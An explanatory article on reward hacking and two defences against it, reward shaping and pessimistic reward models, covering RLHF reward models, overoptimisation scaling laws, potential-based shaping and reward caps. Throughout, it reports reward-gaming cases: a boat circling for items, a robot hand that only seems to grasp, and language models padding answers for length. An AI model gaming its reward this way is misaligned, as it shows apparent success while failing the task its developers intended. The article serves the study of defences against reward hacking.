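# Reward shaping and pessimistic reward models as defences against reward hacking

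## How does a policy come to exploit its reward, and what are the two defences?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system raises its measured score without doing what its designers want, or while doing it worse. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a number for each, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The system is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. The number is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want but usually cannot measure during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded the policy for collecting items as well as for winning, and the boat circled a small area,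 picked up the same items again and again, and never finished the race.

Two families of defence against reward hacking change the reward itself. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward or transforms its scale. Pessimistic reward modelling lowers the estimated reward of outputs on which there is little data. Reward hacking shows up most clearly in the training of language models, where the reward is often itself an estimate.

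### Learning a reward from comparisons

A language model takes a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a decision problem without a given reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. A response doesn't end in a win or a loss, as a game of Go does, so developers have to build the reward from data.

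*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then have this model write two responses to each prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Finally, they train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

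The people who label the pairs supply choices, while the policy needs scores. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, known as the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

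−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over the dataset, where y_w is the response that the person preferred and y_l is the other one. This loss is close to zero when the preferred response is far ahead, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response is far ahead.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result. More important for reward hacking, the loss has no term for responses outside the dataset. The network still scores them by generalising from the responses in the dataset, but no comparison has corrected those scores.

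### The price of drift

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score without restraint. The standard objective, in the form that Rafailov's group and many others give it, is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, the fine-tuned model from which this phase of training starts. The expectation E is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

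This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. In words, the best policy starts from the reference policy and multiplies the weight of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely, with scores one point apart. At β = 10 the better-scored response ends up about 1.1 times as likely as the other, at β = 1 about 2.7 times, and at β = 0.1 about 22,000 times. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost untouched, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response.

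*Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy close to the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the responses varied. But any errors in the score r carry over into the solution. If the reward model overrates a response by half a point, the policy at β = 0.1 gives that response about 148 times as much weight, relative to the others, as it would with the correct score. The penalty for a given departure from the reference policy is the same whether the departure leads to better responses or merely overrated ones.

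Nobody can compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so developers approximate it. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the weights in small, clipped steps. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and makes a response more likely only to the extent that its reward exceeds that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, comparing each score with the group's average. *Direct Preference Optimization* rearranges the exact solution so that developers can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

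### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if a reward model's errors average out to zero, the response it scores highest is likely to be overrated, because choosing the highest score favours responses with errors in their favour as well as good ones. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem for any policy optimised against a learned model, even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

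*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the effect when true qualities and measurement errors both follow bell curves. Let h² be the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences. On average, a fraction 1 − h² of the top-scoring candidate's measured lead over the mean is then error, provided that the evaluator scores all the candidates on fresh data. For example, if true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 1, h² is one half. The best of 100 responses will then have a measured lead of about 3.5 points, of which about half, or 1.8 points, is error.

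In this picture, true quality rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising however many responses one samples. For true quality to fall, the errors have to grow as the search moves away from familiar data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a small example with noiseless data, in which the true outcome is best at an intermediate level of some treatment and zero at the highest level. A simplified model fitted to the historical data is calibrated and accurate on average over the levels people had tried. Optimising against it nevertheless selects the highest level, where it predicts a result comparable to the best attainable one instead of zero.

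### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring this in language models is expensive because tracking true quality through a training run takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced those judgements with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. Later work has often copied this synthetic set-up. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-era policies against the proxies, using best-of-N and PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

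The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off, and then fell, which is the stage that researchers call overoptimisation. Gao and his co-authors found simple curves for the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for two fitted constants, they are:

- best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

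The constant a describes the early gains and b the later damage. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at d = a / (2b), and going beyond that point lowers true reward. The team fitted the best-of-N formula on runs with N up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results of runs with N up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. The experiment covered only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same divergence.

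The results for the KL penalty were less encouraging. Gao and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to zero in most PPO runs and varied it in one series. At any given divergence, a positive β raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. In this set-up, it limited how far the policy moved towards the exploit without making the exploit less attractive. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and PPO's own clipping already slows the drift, so the result does not establish that the penalty never helps.

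The same curve appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments of the responses replace the gold score. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes the same shape in ordinary training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while downstream evaluation scores peak and then decline.

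Gao's group could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, in a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, that no policy can gain more than

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

over the reference policy. K is the divergence the policy may spend, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no evidence left to draw on and only risks exploiting the proxy. The logarithm is bad news for anyone who hopes to buy safety with data, since M has to multiply many times over before the ceiling moves much.

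Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels and tested with best-of-N, the best attainable gold score grew with the square root of log M. This fit had an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.57 for linear growth in M and 0.80 for growth with the square root of M. Growth with log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also only selected and reweighted responses sampled from the reference policy, and did not train a policy.

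### Missing data and biased data

The gold score falls because the proxy incorrectly scores the responses that optimisation favours. These errors can have two causes, and the defences differ in which they address.

One reason a policy comes to exploit its reward is missing data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions of the output space that the reward model's training data hardly covered, where the score is an extrapolation. Gao and his co-authors, who attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to this kind of failure, give the example of length. If the longer response was always the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is always better. The policy then writes responses longer than any that people judged, including at lengths where this rule no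 longer holds.

The other reason is a consistent bias in the data. Wang and colleagues point to an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, which consistently won approval from the people who compared responses. The reward model has plenty of data on these preferences and learns them accurately, but the annotators approved of something other than what the designers wanted. Gao's paper mentions a robotic hand trained on feedback from people who judged what they could see. It learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

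More comparisons help with missing data if they cover the responses that the policy now produces, but more comparisons from the same annotators only repeat a bias that those annotators share. Training several reward models separately (an ensemble) can help distinguish the two causes, because the models tend to disagree where data are thin but may all agree on a bias that they all learned. In practice, the two causes occur together. For example, annotators may favour long responses, and the policy may then produce responses longer than any they read.

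The gold-model experiments cover only part of this. They treat the gold model's labels as the truth, so the labels cannot be systematically wrong, which Gao's team names as the main limitation of its work. Aouad's experiment has the same limitation. In one variant, a third of the labels differed from the gold ranking and the growth in M kept its shape, but those errors were random, so they average out, unlike a shared preference for confident prose.

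### Shaping and pessimism

Both families of defence replace the score r with a modified score r′ and then optimise the policy as before, but they differ in what the modification depends on.

"Reward shaping" has two senses in the literature. The older one is additive shaping:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + F(x, y)

The term F is a bonus or penalty that the designer writes, and it can depend on anything about the response, such as its length, its format or the number of correct intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues cite DAPO, a training method that penalises responses over a set length and increases the penalty the further they exceed it. They describe shaping as a way to speed up learning or encourage desired behaviour without much altering which policy is optimal. One strict form, potential-based shaping, guarantees that the set of optimal policies stays the same. A designer who uses F against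 a known exploit often wants to change the optimal policy, so that an exploit that is optimal under r is no longer optimal under r′.

The other sense is reward transformation:

r′(x, y) = f( r(x, y) )

In reward shaping, the designer passes the score through a function f, such as a cap or a sigmoid that flattens out at high scores. The shaped reward depends only on the score, so two responses with equal scores get equal rewards.

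A pessimistic estimate subtracts a charge for uncertainty:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

The quantity u measures how uncertain the reward estimate is for this particular response, and λ, the strength of pessimism, sets how much each unit of uncertainty lowers the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, define pessimism as lowering rewards where the reward model is uncertain. They also point out that a standard reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss returns one number and no measure of its own uncertainty. A pessimistic method therefore has to get u from another source, such as the disagreement within an ensemble.

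The penalty λ · u resembles the KL penalty, which is weighted by β and grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. But λ · u grows as a response gets further from the evidence behind its score. A response that the reference policy would almost never write can still resemble many that people have compared. The KL penalty for such a response is large, but a pessimistic estimate barely lowers its score.

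## Can added guidance rewards stop exploitation?

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up learning. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which a policy that starts by acting at random may never reach, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. The policy can then exploit these added rewards instead of doing the task. A theorem from 1999 gives a form of shaping that prevents this, but its guarantee covers only the added rewards, so any fault in the original reward remains.

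### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a simulated agent (a learning system) to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward for riding towards the goal on one half of each circle and was not punished for riding away on the other.

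A corridor shows the arithmetic. Suppose the goal lies five steps from the start, pays 10 and ends the episode. As guidance, the designer adds +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away. Rewards also lose value with delay: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value, where γ, the discount factor, is 0.99 here. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns about 4.9 in guidance and 9.6 for the goal, or 14.5 in total. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns

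1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

Even an agent next to the goal does better by turning round, since finishing would earn it only 11. The reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 before finishing was the better choice. At a discount factor of 0.999, the loop is worth about 500.

The obvious fix, a penalty of 1 for every step away, nearly works. Each penalty arrives one step after the bonus it should cancel, so it counts for slightly less, and the endless loop is still worth about 0.5.

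### A bonus that cancels exactly

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, removed the remainder. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the agent's starting square in the corridor has a potential of 0 and the next square has a potential of 1, stepping forward earns 0.99 · 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping back earns 0.99 · 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The loop that was worth 50 now earns 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.

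The same cancellation happens on every path. Write s₀, s₁, … , s_T for the states that the agent passes through, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

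If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. If the episode does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng et al. also proved the converse, that without further knowledge of the environment's dynamics and rewards, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

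The proof requires the discount factor in F to be the one the agent uses to value its rewards, and the potential to depend on the state alone. The potential must also be zero at the end of an episode. Suppose the corridor has a side door that ends the episode and gives no reward of its own, but the designer leaves its potential at 15. An agent that exits through the side door after five steps keeps about 14.3 of shaping reward that a final potential of zero would have cancelled, while reaching the goal at the same distance earns 9.6.

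Training runs usually limit episodes to a fixed number of steps, and researchers differ on whether reaching that limit counts as an ending. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, require the potential to be zero at the limit too. Other experimenters leave the potential unchanged and accept a small error. With a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, that error is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

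### An unchanged optimum and a misled learner

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) considers agents that learn by keeping a running estimate of how much each action will earn. It shows that adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as leaving the rewards alone and adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates. The guidance therefore acts as a first guess, which experience later overrides.

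Reward shaping can fail even with an ideal potential if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. In a 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko tested agents on a 25×25 grid, using as the potential the true value of each state, meaning the discounted reward the best policy would earn from there. With this potential, every optimal move earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other move earns less. Agents whose initial estimates were all 1, or all −1, still failed to settle within 100,000 training steps, while initial estimates of 0.01 worked well. At 1, every untried move looks better than the right one, and at −1, almost any move the agent tries first looks like a success.

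Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested potentials on a more dangerous task. An agent must cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, passing through the only gap in a line of lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. The agent sees only a small window of squares around it and learns by PPO. Each square's potential is minus its distance to the goal, divided by the distance from the start to the goal, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. In one version they measured distance in a straight line through the lava, and in another along the shortest safe path.

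Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero, which is also the highest potential on the map. Halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, the potential is −0.5. A step into lava from there earns 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, entering lava has no advantage, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent enters lava or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal earns the task reward. An agent early in training hasn't learned this yet, and the largest immediate reward it can get is for stepping into lava.

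The table gives the results for the lava task, with ten runs per cell. Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps. Success is the average success rate on unseen maps over all of training.

| Guidance | Early deaths, 7×7 window | Early deaths, 5×5 window | Success, 7×7 window | Success, 5×5 window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
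| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Bonus for progress, no charge for retreat | 7.7% | not run | 0.00 | not run |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths and did not detectably improve success. The shortest-path potential helped considerably, although with the larger window its advantage over no guidance was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). It also required a map of the lava, which the agent never saw. The researchers preregistered the success comparisons and treat the death rates as exploratory. Lowering the potential of squares next to lava changed almost nothing. A potential cannot penalise the fatal step itself, because the lava square's potential must stay at zero.

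The last row shows the same problem as the bicycle example. This bonus used the same straight-line distances but rewarded progress without penalising retreat. The agents did not learn to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs with it, ten on the lava task and ten on an easier one with a wall in place of the lava. The trained agents moved in loops in nearly every episode, which is presumably also why so few of them reached the lava.

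On the easier task with the smaller window, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential looped until time ran out and never learned the task, while every run without guidance learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that negative potentials were the cause, because an agent that stands still at potential Φ earns (γ − 1)Φ per step, which is a small positive reward when Φ is below zero. They shifted the potential upwards so that standing still earned a negative reward, but two of ten runs still failed, and the failures remain unexplained.

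The tasks are small and the study used a single PPO configuration, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings, though the gap between theorem and practice probably does. The theorem is about discounted reward totals over whole episodes, while PPO learns from individual rewards, estimates over short stretches and, in this study, rewards that the software keeps rescaling. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of twelve families of methods, treats such rescaling and learned critics as places where the guarantee may not hold.

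### Potentials that nobody has to write

Designing a good potential requires knowledge of the task, such as where the lava is. Several groups have tried to obtain one automatically. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. On 40 Atari games, this improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tested six non-zero constants on each game and reported the best one. Their convergence proof also covers positive constants only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at their discount factor, but a constant of about 2 worked best overall.

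Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, derive the potential from a model that reads images and text. The model receives a one-line description of the goal and pairs of camera images from a simulated robot arm, and picks the image in each pair that looks closer to success. A network learns a score from these choices, much as a reward model does, and that score is the potential. The model often chose wrongly, with accuracy between 48% and 75% across seven tasks, when always picking the same side would get 49.5%. On four of the tasks, it picked the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of what the images showed.

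The most important comparison is with an earlier method that learns from the same kind of choices but adds the learned score directly to the reward. Adding the score directly interfered with learning a good policy on three of the five tasks in the main comparison. The potential-based version improved on the unshaped reward in all five, and improved slightly on two further tasks where the labels were no better than chance. In a separate test of 20 runs per setting, the researchers replaced the model with a source of labels that were all wrong. The agent learned more slowly, but it still learned the same task. The method still requires someone to set a cap on the potential by hand, which the researchers put at 0.9 to keep it below the reward of 1 for success.

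All of this assumes that guidance can be expressed as a score for states, but advice is often about actions, such as "turn right here". If the potential depends on the action a as well as the state, the value of each action shifts by its own amount, Φ(s, a). This can change the ranking of actions within a state, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses. A 2015 method appeared to avoid this correction by learning the potential from the advice during training, starting from zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which shares an author with the original method, identified an error in that method's proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. A corrected version preserved the optimal policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning, so the paper proposed fading the advice out to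 zero instead.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fading and two other invariant methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. None of the three beat the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. With fading, the score dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Agents trained with another of the methods never scored a point. That method subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode becomes a penalty about 23,000 times as large.

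Their own method keeps one value estimate for the game's reward and another for the bonus. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look better or a good action look worse, with actions judged by the game's reward alone. This preserves the best policy while letting the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which no potential over states allows. The 1999 converse still holds, because the method uses estimates of this particular environment's rewards. A version that phases the adjustment in gradually scored higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). However, the proof assumes that training doesn't settle on a policy it could improve by changing one action in one state. It also assumes exact value estimates, and an agent in the middle of training has only rough ones.

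### The fault that stays in the reward

In each of these experiments, the underlying reward was right, or the researchers treated it as right. The robot's simulator, for example, could detect whether the drawer was open. A proxy reward may be wrong, and the theorem is then a drawback, because whatever policy is best under the faulty reward is still best after shaping.

In the boat race from the previous section, for example, the designers could add a potential that rises as the boat advances along the course. The shaping would very nearly cancel over each small circle, the boat would still earn reward from the items, and circling would still earn more than finishing, by the same margin as before. In the corridor, the +1 per forward step was harmful guidance that a potential could replace. If the +1 had been part of the original reward, the loop would be worth 50 and the walk to the goal 14.5,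 and any potential would subtract the same amount from both. Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly point out that the incentive to end in the goal has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

Shaping could even lead the agent to an exploit sooner. This should happen if the guidance works as intended but the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, and those estimates reflect a faulty reward. A designer could instead assign low potentials to states around a known exploit to delay its discovery. That could help in a short training run, but the potential is only an initial guess at each state's value, and an agent that trains for long enough will correct it.

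For a language model that KL-penalised training optimises, the guarantee shrinks to almost nothing. Treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. The episode ends after the response, so the final potential is zero and the shaping term is γ · 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x). It depends on the prompt alone. Put any such term c(x) into the exact solution from the previous section:

π′(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) + c(x)) / β ) / Z′(x)

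The factor exp( c(x) / β ) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it also multiplies the normalising constant, giving Z′(x) = exp( c(x) / β ) · Z(x). The factor therefore cancels, and the policy doesn't change. Adamczyk and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the freedom to shape rewards in this kind of regularised problem to the same normalising condition. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt also leaves the policy unchanged, if the designer does nothing else to the result. In GRPO, a prompt-only term cancels earlier, when the algorithm subtracts the group's average score.

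The conclusion also holds when the response is split into tokens. A designer can assign a potential to every partial response and reward each token with the change in potential, which may help the algorithm work out which part of a response earned the score. With no discounting, these rewards still add up to −Φ(x) for any complete response. Step scores for reasoning keep this guarantee only if they are also differences in potential.

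A term that depends on the response changes the policy, and the KL penalty makes the condition for leaving the policy unchanged stricter than it is for the corridor. Without the penalty, only which action is best matters, so a small bonus may not change the policy. With the penalty, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses contains the factor exp( (F₁ − F₂) / β ), where F₁ and F₂ are their added terms, so any difference between the terms shifts the ratio.

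Suppose a reward model gives a padded answer 3 and a concise one 2, although people prefer the concise one, and the reference policy finds both equally likely. At β = 1, the trained policy writes the padded answer about 2.7 times as often. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change this ratio. A length penalty that subtracts 2 from the padded answer's reward reverses it, making the concise answer about 2.7 times as likely. The penalty is meant to change the best policy, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. On another prompt, the extra length may be proof steps that the reader needs, and the same penalty would then make the better answer less likely.

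## What does capping or flattening the reward achieve?

A length penalty helps only if the designer knows that padding is the exploit. Flattening high scores requires less knowledge because it assumes only that an extreme score is more likely to reflect an error than an extremely good answer. It works on any task, but it can't separate a good response from an exploit with the same score.

### Caps, clipping and rescaling

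Researchers first bounded rewards for convenience. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent that learned to play seven video games with the same training settings. Score scales vary greatly between games, so during training the designers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. After this clipping, two coins worth 10 points each give a total reward of 2, while one treasure worth 1,000 points gives only 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) argues that clipping changes the objective, sometimes producing qualitatively different behaviour, and proposes adaptive rescaling instead.

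*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, lists a cap on the maximum reward among possible defences against reward hacking. A cap removes the incentive for strategies with a tiny chance of a very large reward. It does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes when the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, because closing them earns only the ordinary reward for a clean room.

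According to the agenda, designers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. In the corridor from the previous section, no step of the endless loop gave a reward above 1, so a cap of 1 per step would reduce only the reward for reaching the goal and leave the loop's total at 50. Capping the total at 14.5, the amount an agent gets by walking straight to the goal, would remove the loop's advantage, but reaching the goal would still be no better than circling.

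For language models, developers have tried three simple transformations. Let μ and s be the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training:

- standardising: r′ = (r − μ) / s
- clipping: r′ = r, limited to the range from μ − s to μ + s
- min–max scaling: r′ = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min), with the lowest and highest scores so far

Of the three methods, only clipping is nonlinear, while the other two shift and rescale the scores. In the exact solution for KL-penalised training, the shift cancels, and dividing every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by that constant. For example, if scores run from 0 to 20, min–max scaling with β = 0.005 has the same optimum as the raw score with β = 0.1.

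*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that PPO runs followed much the same course with and without reward scaling. It also found that a good clipping bound is hard to find in a limited number of trials, and recommends combining loose bounds with other constraints. A bound based on running statistics also becomes a weaker defence when the policy finds an exploit, because the higher scores raise the running mean μ and, with it, the ceiling.

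### One exploit under different ceilings

A small calculation with invented inputs shows how a ceiling interacts with the KL penalty. The resulting percentages come from putting those inputs into the exact solution, not from an experiment. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.99% of the time and an exploit 0.01% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 3 and 20. The table gives each response's probability under the best policy for several rewards. The sigmoid uses the plain answer's score of 0 as its zero point.

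| Reward | β | Plain answer | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Ceiling of 5 | 1 | 30.8% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| Ceiling of 5 | 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| Ceiling of 3 | 0.1 | under 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0.02% |
| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 8.9% | 91.0% | 0.1% |
| Sigmoid | 0.005 | under 0.01% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

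The ceiling of 5 cuts the exploit's lead over the good answer from 17 points to 2. At β = 1, a lead of 2 multiplies the exploit's relative weight by about 7, so the exploit, which starts out 999 times rarer, remains much rarer than the good answer. At β = 0.1, the same lead multiplies it by 485 million. A ceiling of 3 would make the two scores equal and keep the exploit 999 times rarer at every β. But to set it there, the designer would have to know the score of the best honest answer to this prompt, and an even better answer with a score of 4 would earn nothing extra.

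The sigmoid turns the three scores into 0.5, 0.953 and almost exactly 1. At β = 1, no response can gain more than a factor of e (about 2.7) over another, so the sigmoid limits the good answer as well as the exploit. At β = 0.005, the exploit's lead of 0.047 over the good answer multiplies its relative weight by about 13,000, so the exploit dominates again.

With the raw score, no value of β makes the good answer the most likely one, because any penalty weak enough to make it more likely than the plain answer also makes the exploit more likely than both. With a ceiling of 5, the good answer is the most likely when β is between about 0.29 and 1.4. With the sigmoid, the range is about 0.007 to 0.21. Flattening the reward therefore makes β easier to choose but doesn't remove the need to choose it.

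### Turning a score into a probability

Any increasing function that levels off would flatten the reward, and the choice among them looks arbitrary. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a statement of what training should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a fixed reference response to the same prompt. A natural target for training is then the distribution of the reference policy's responses, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the target gives each response a probability proportional to

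π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

The exact solution at β = 1 gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r′(x, y) ). The two agree if r′ is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a response beats the reference response is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The transformed reward is therefore

r′ = log σ( r − r_ref )

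Far below r_ref, this function is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1. Above r_ref, it soon flattens and never exceeds 0. Suppose two responses would beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, using the raw score multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, compared with the reference policy, while using the transformed score multiplies it by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

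Subtracting r_ref matters because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. In the team's tests, applying the log-sigmoid with a reference value of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since r_ref depends only on the prompt.

The logarithm also gives a way to combine several rewards. Adding log-probabilities corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of two transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. A large surplus on one property can therefore no longer make up for a failure on the other. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another manages 45% and 99%. The raw scores add up to 4.39 in both cases, so training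 on their sum favours neither. The transformed sums correspond to probabilities of 0.81 and 0.45, and at β = 1 the balanced response gains a factor of 1.8.

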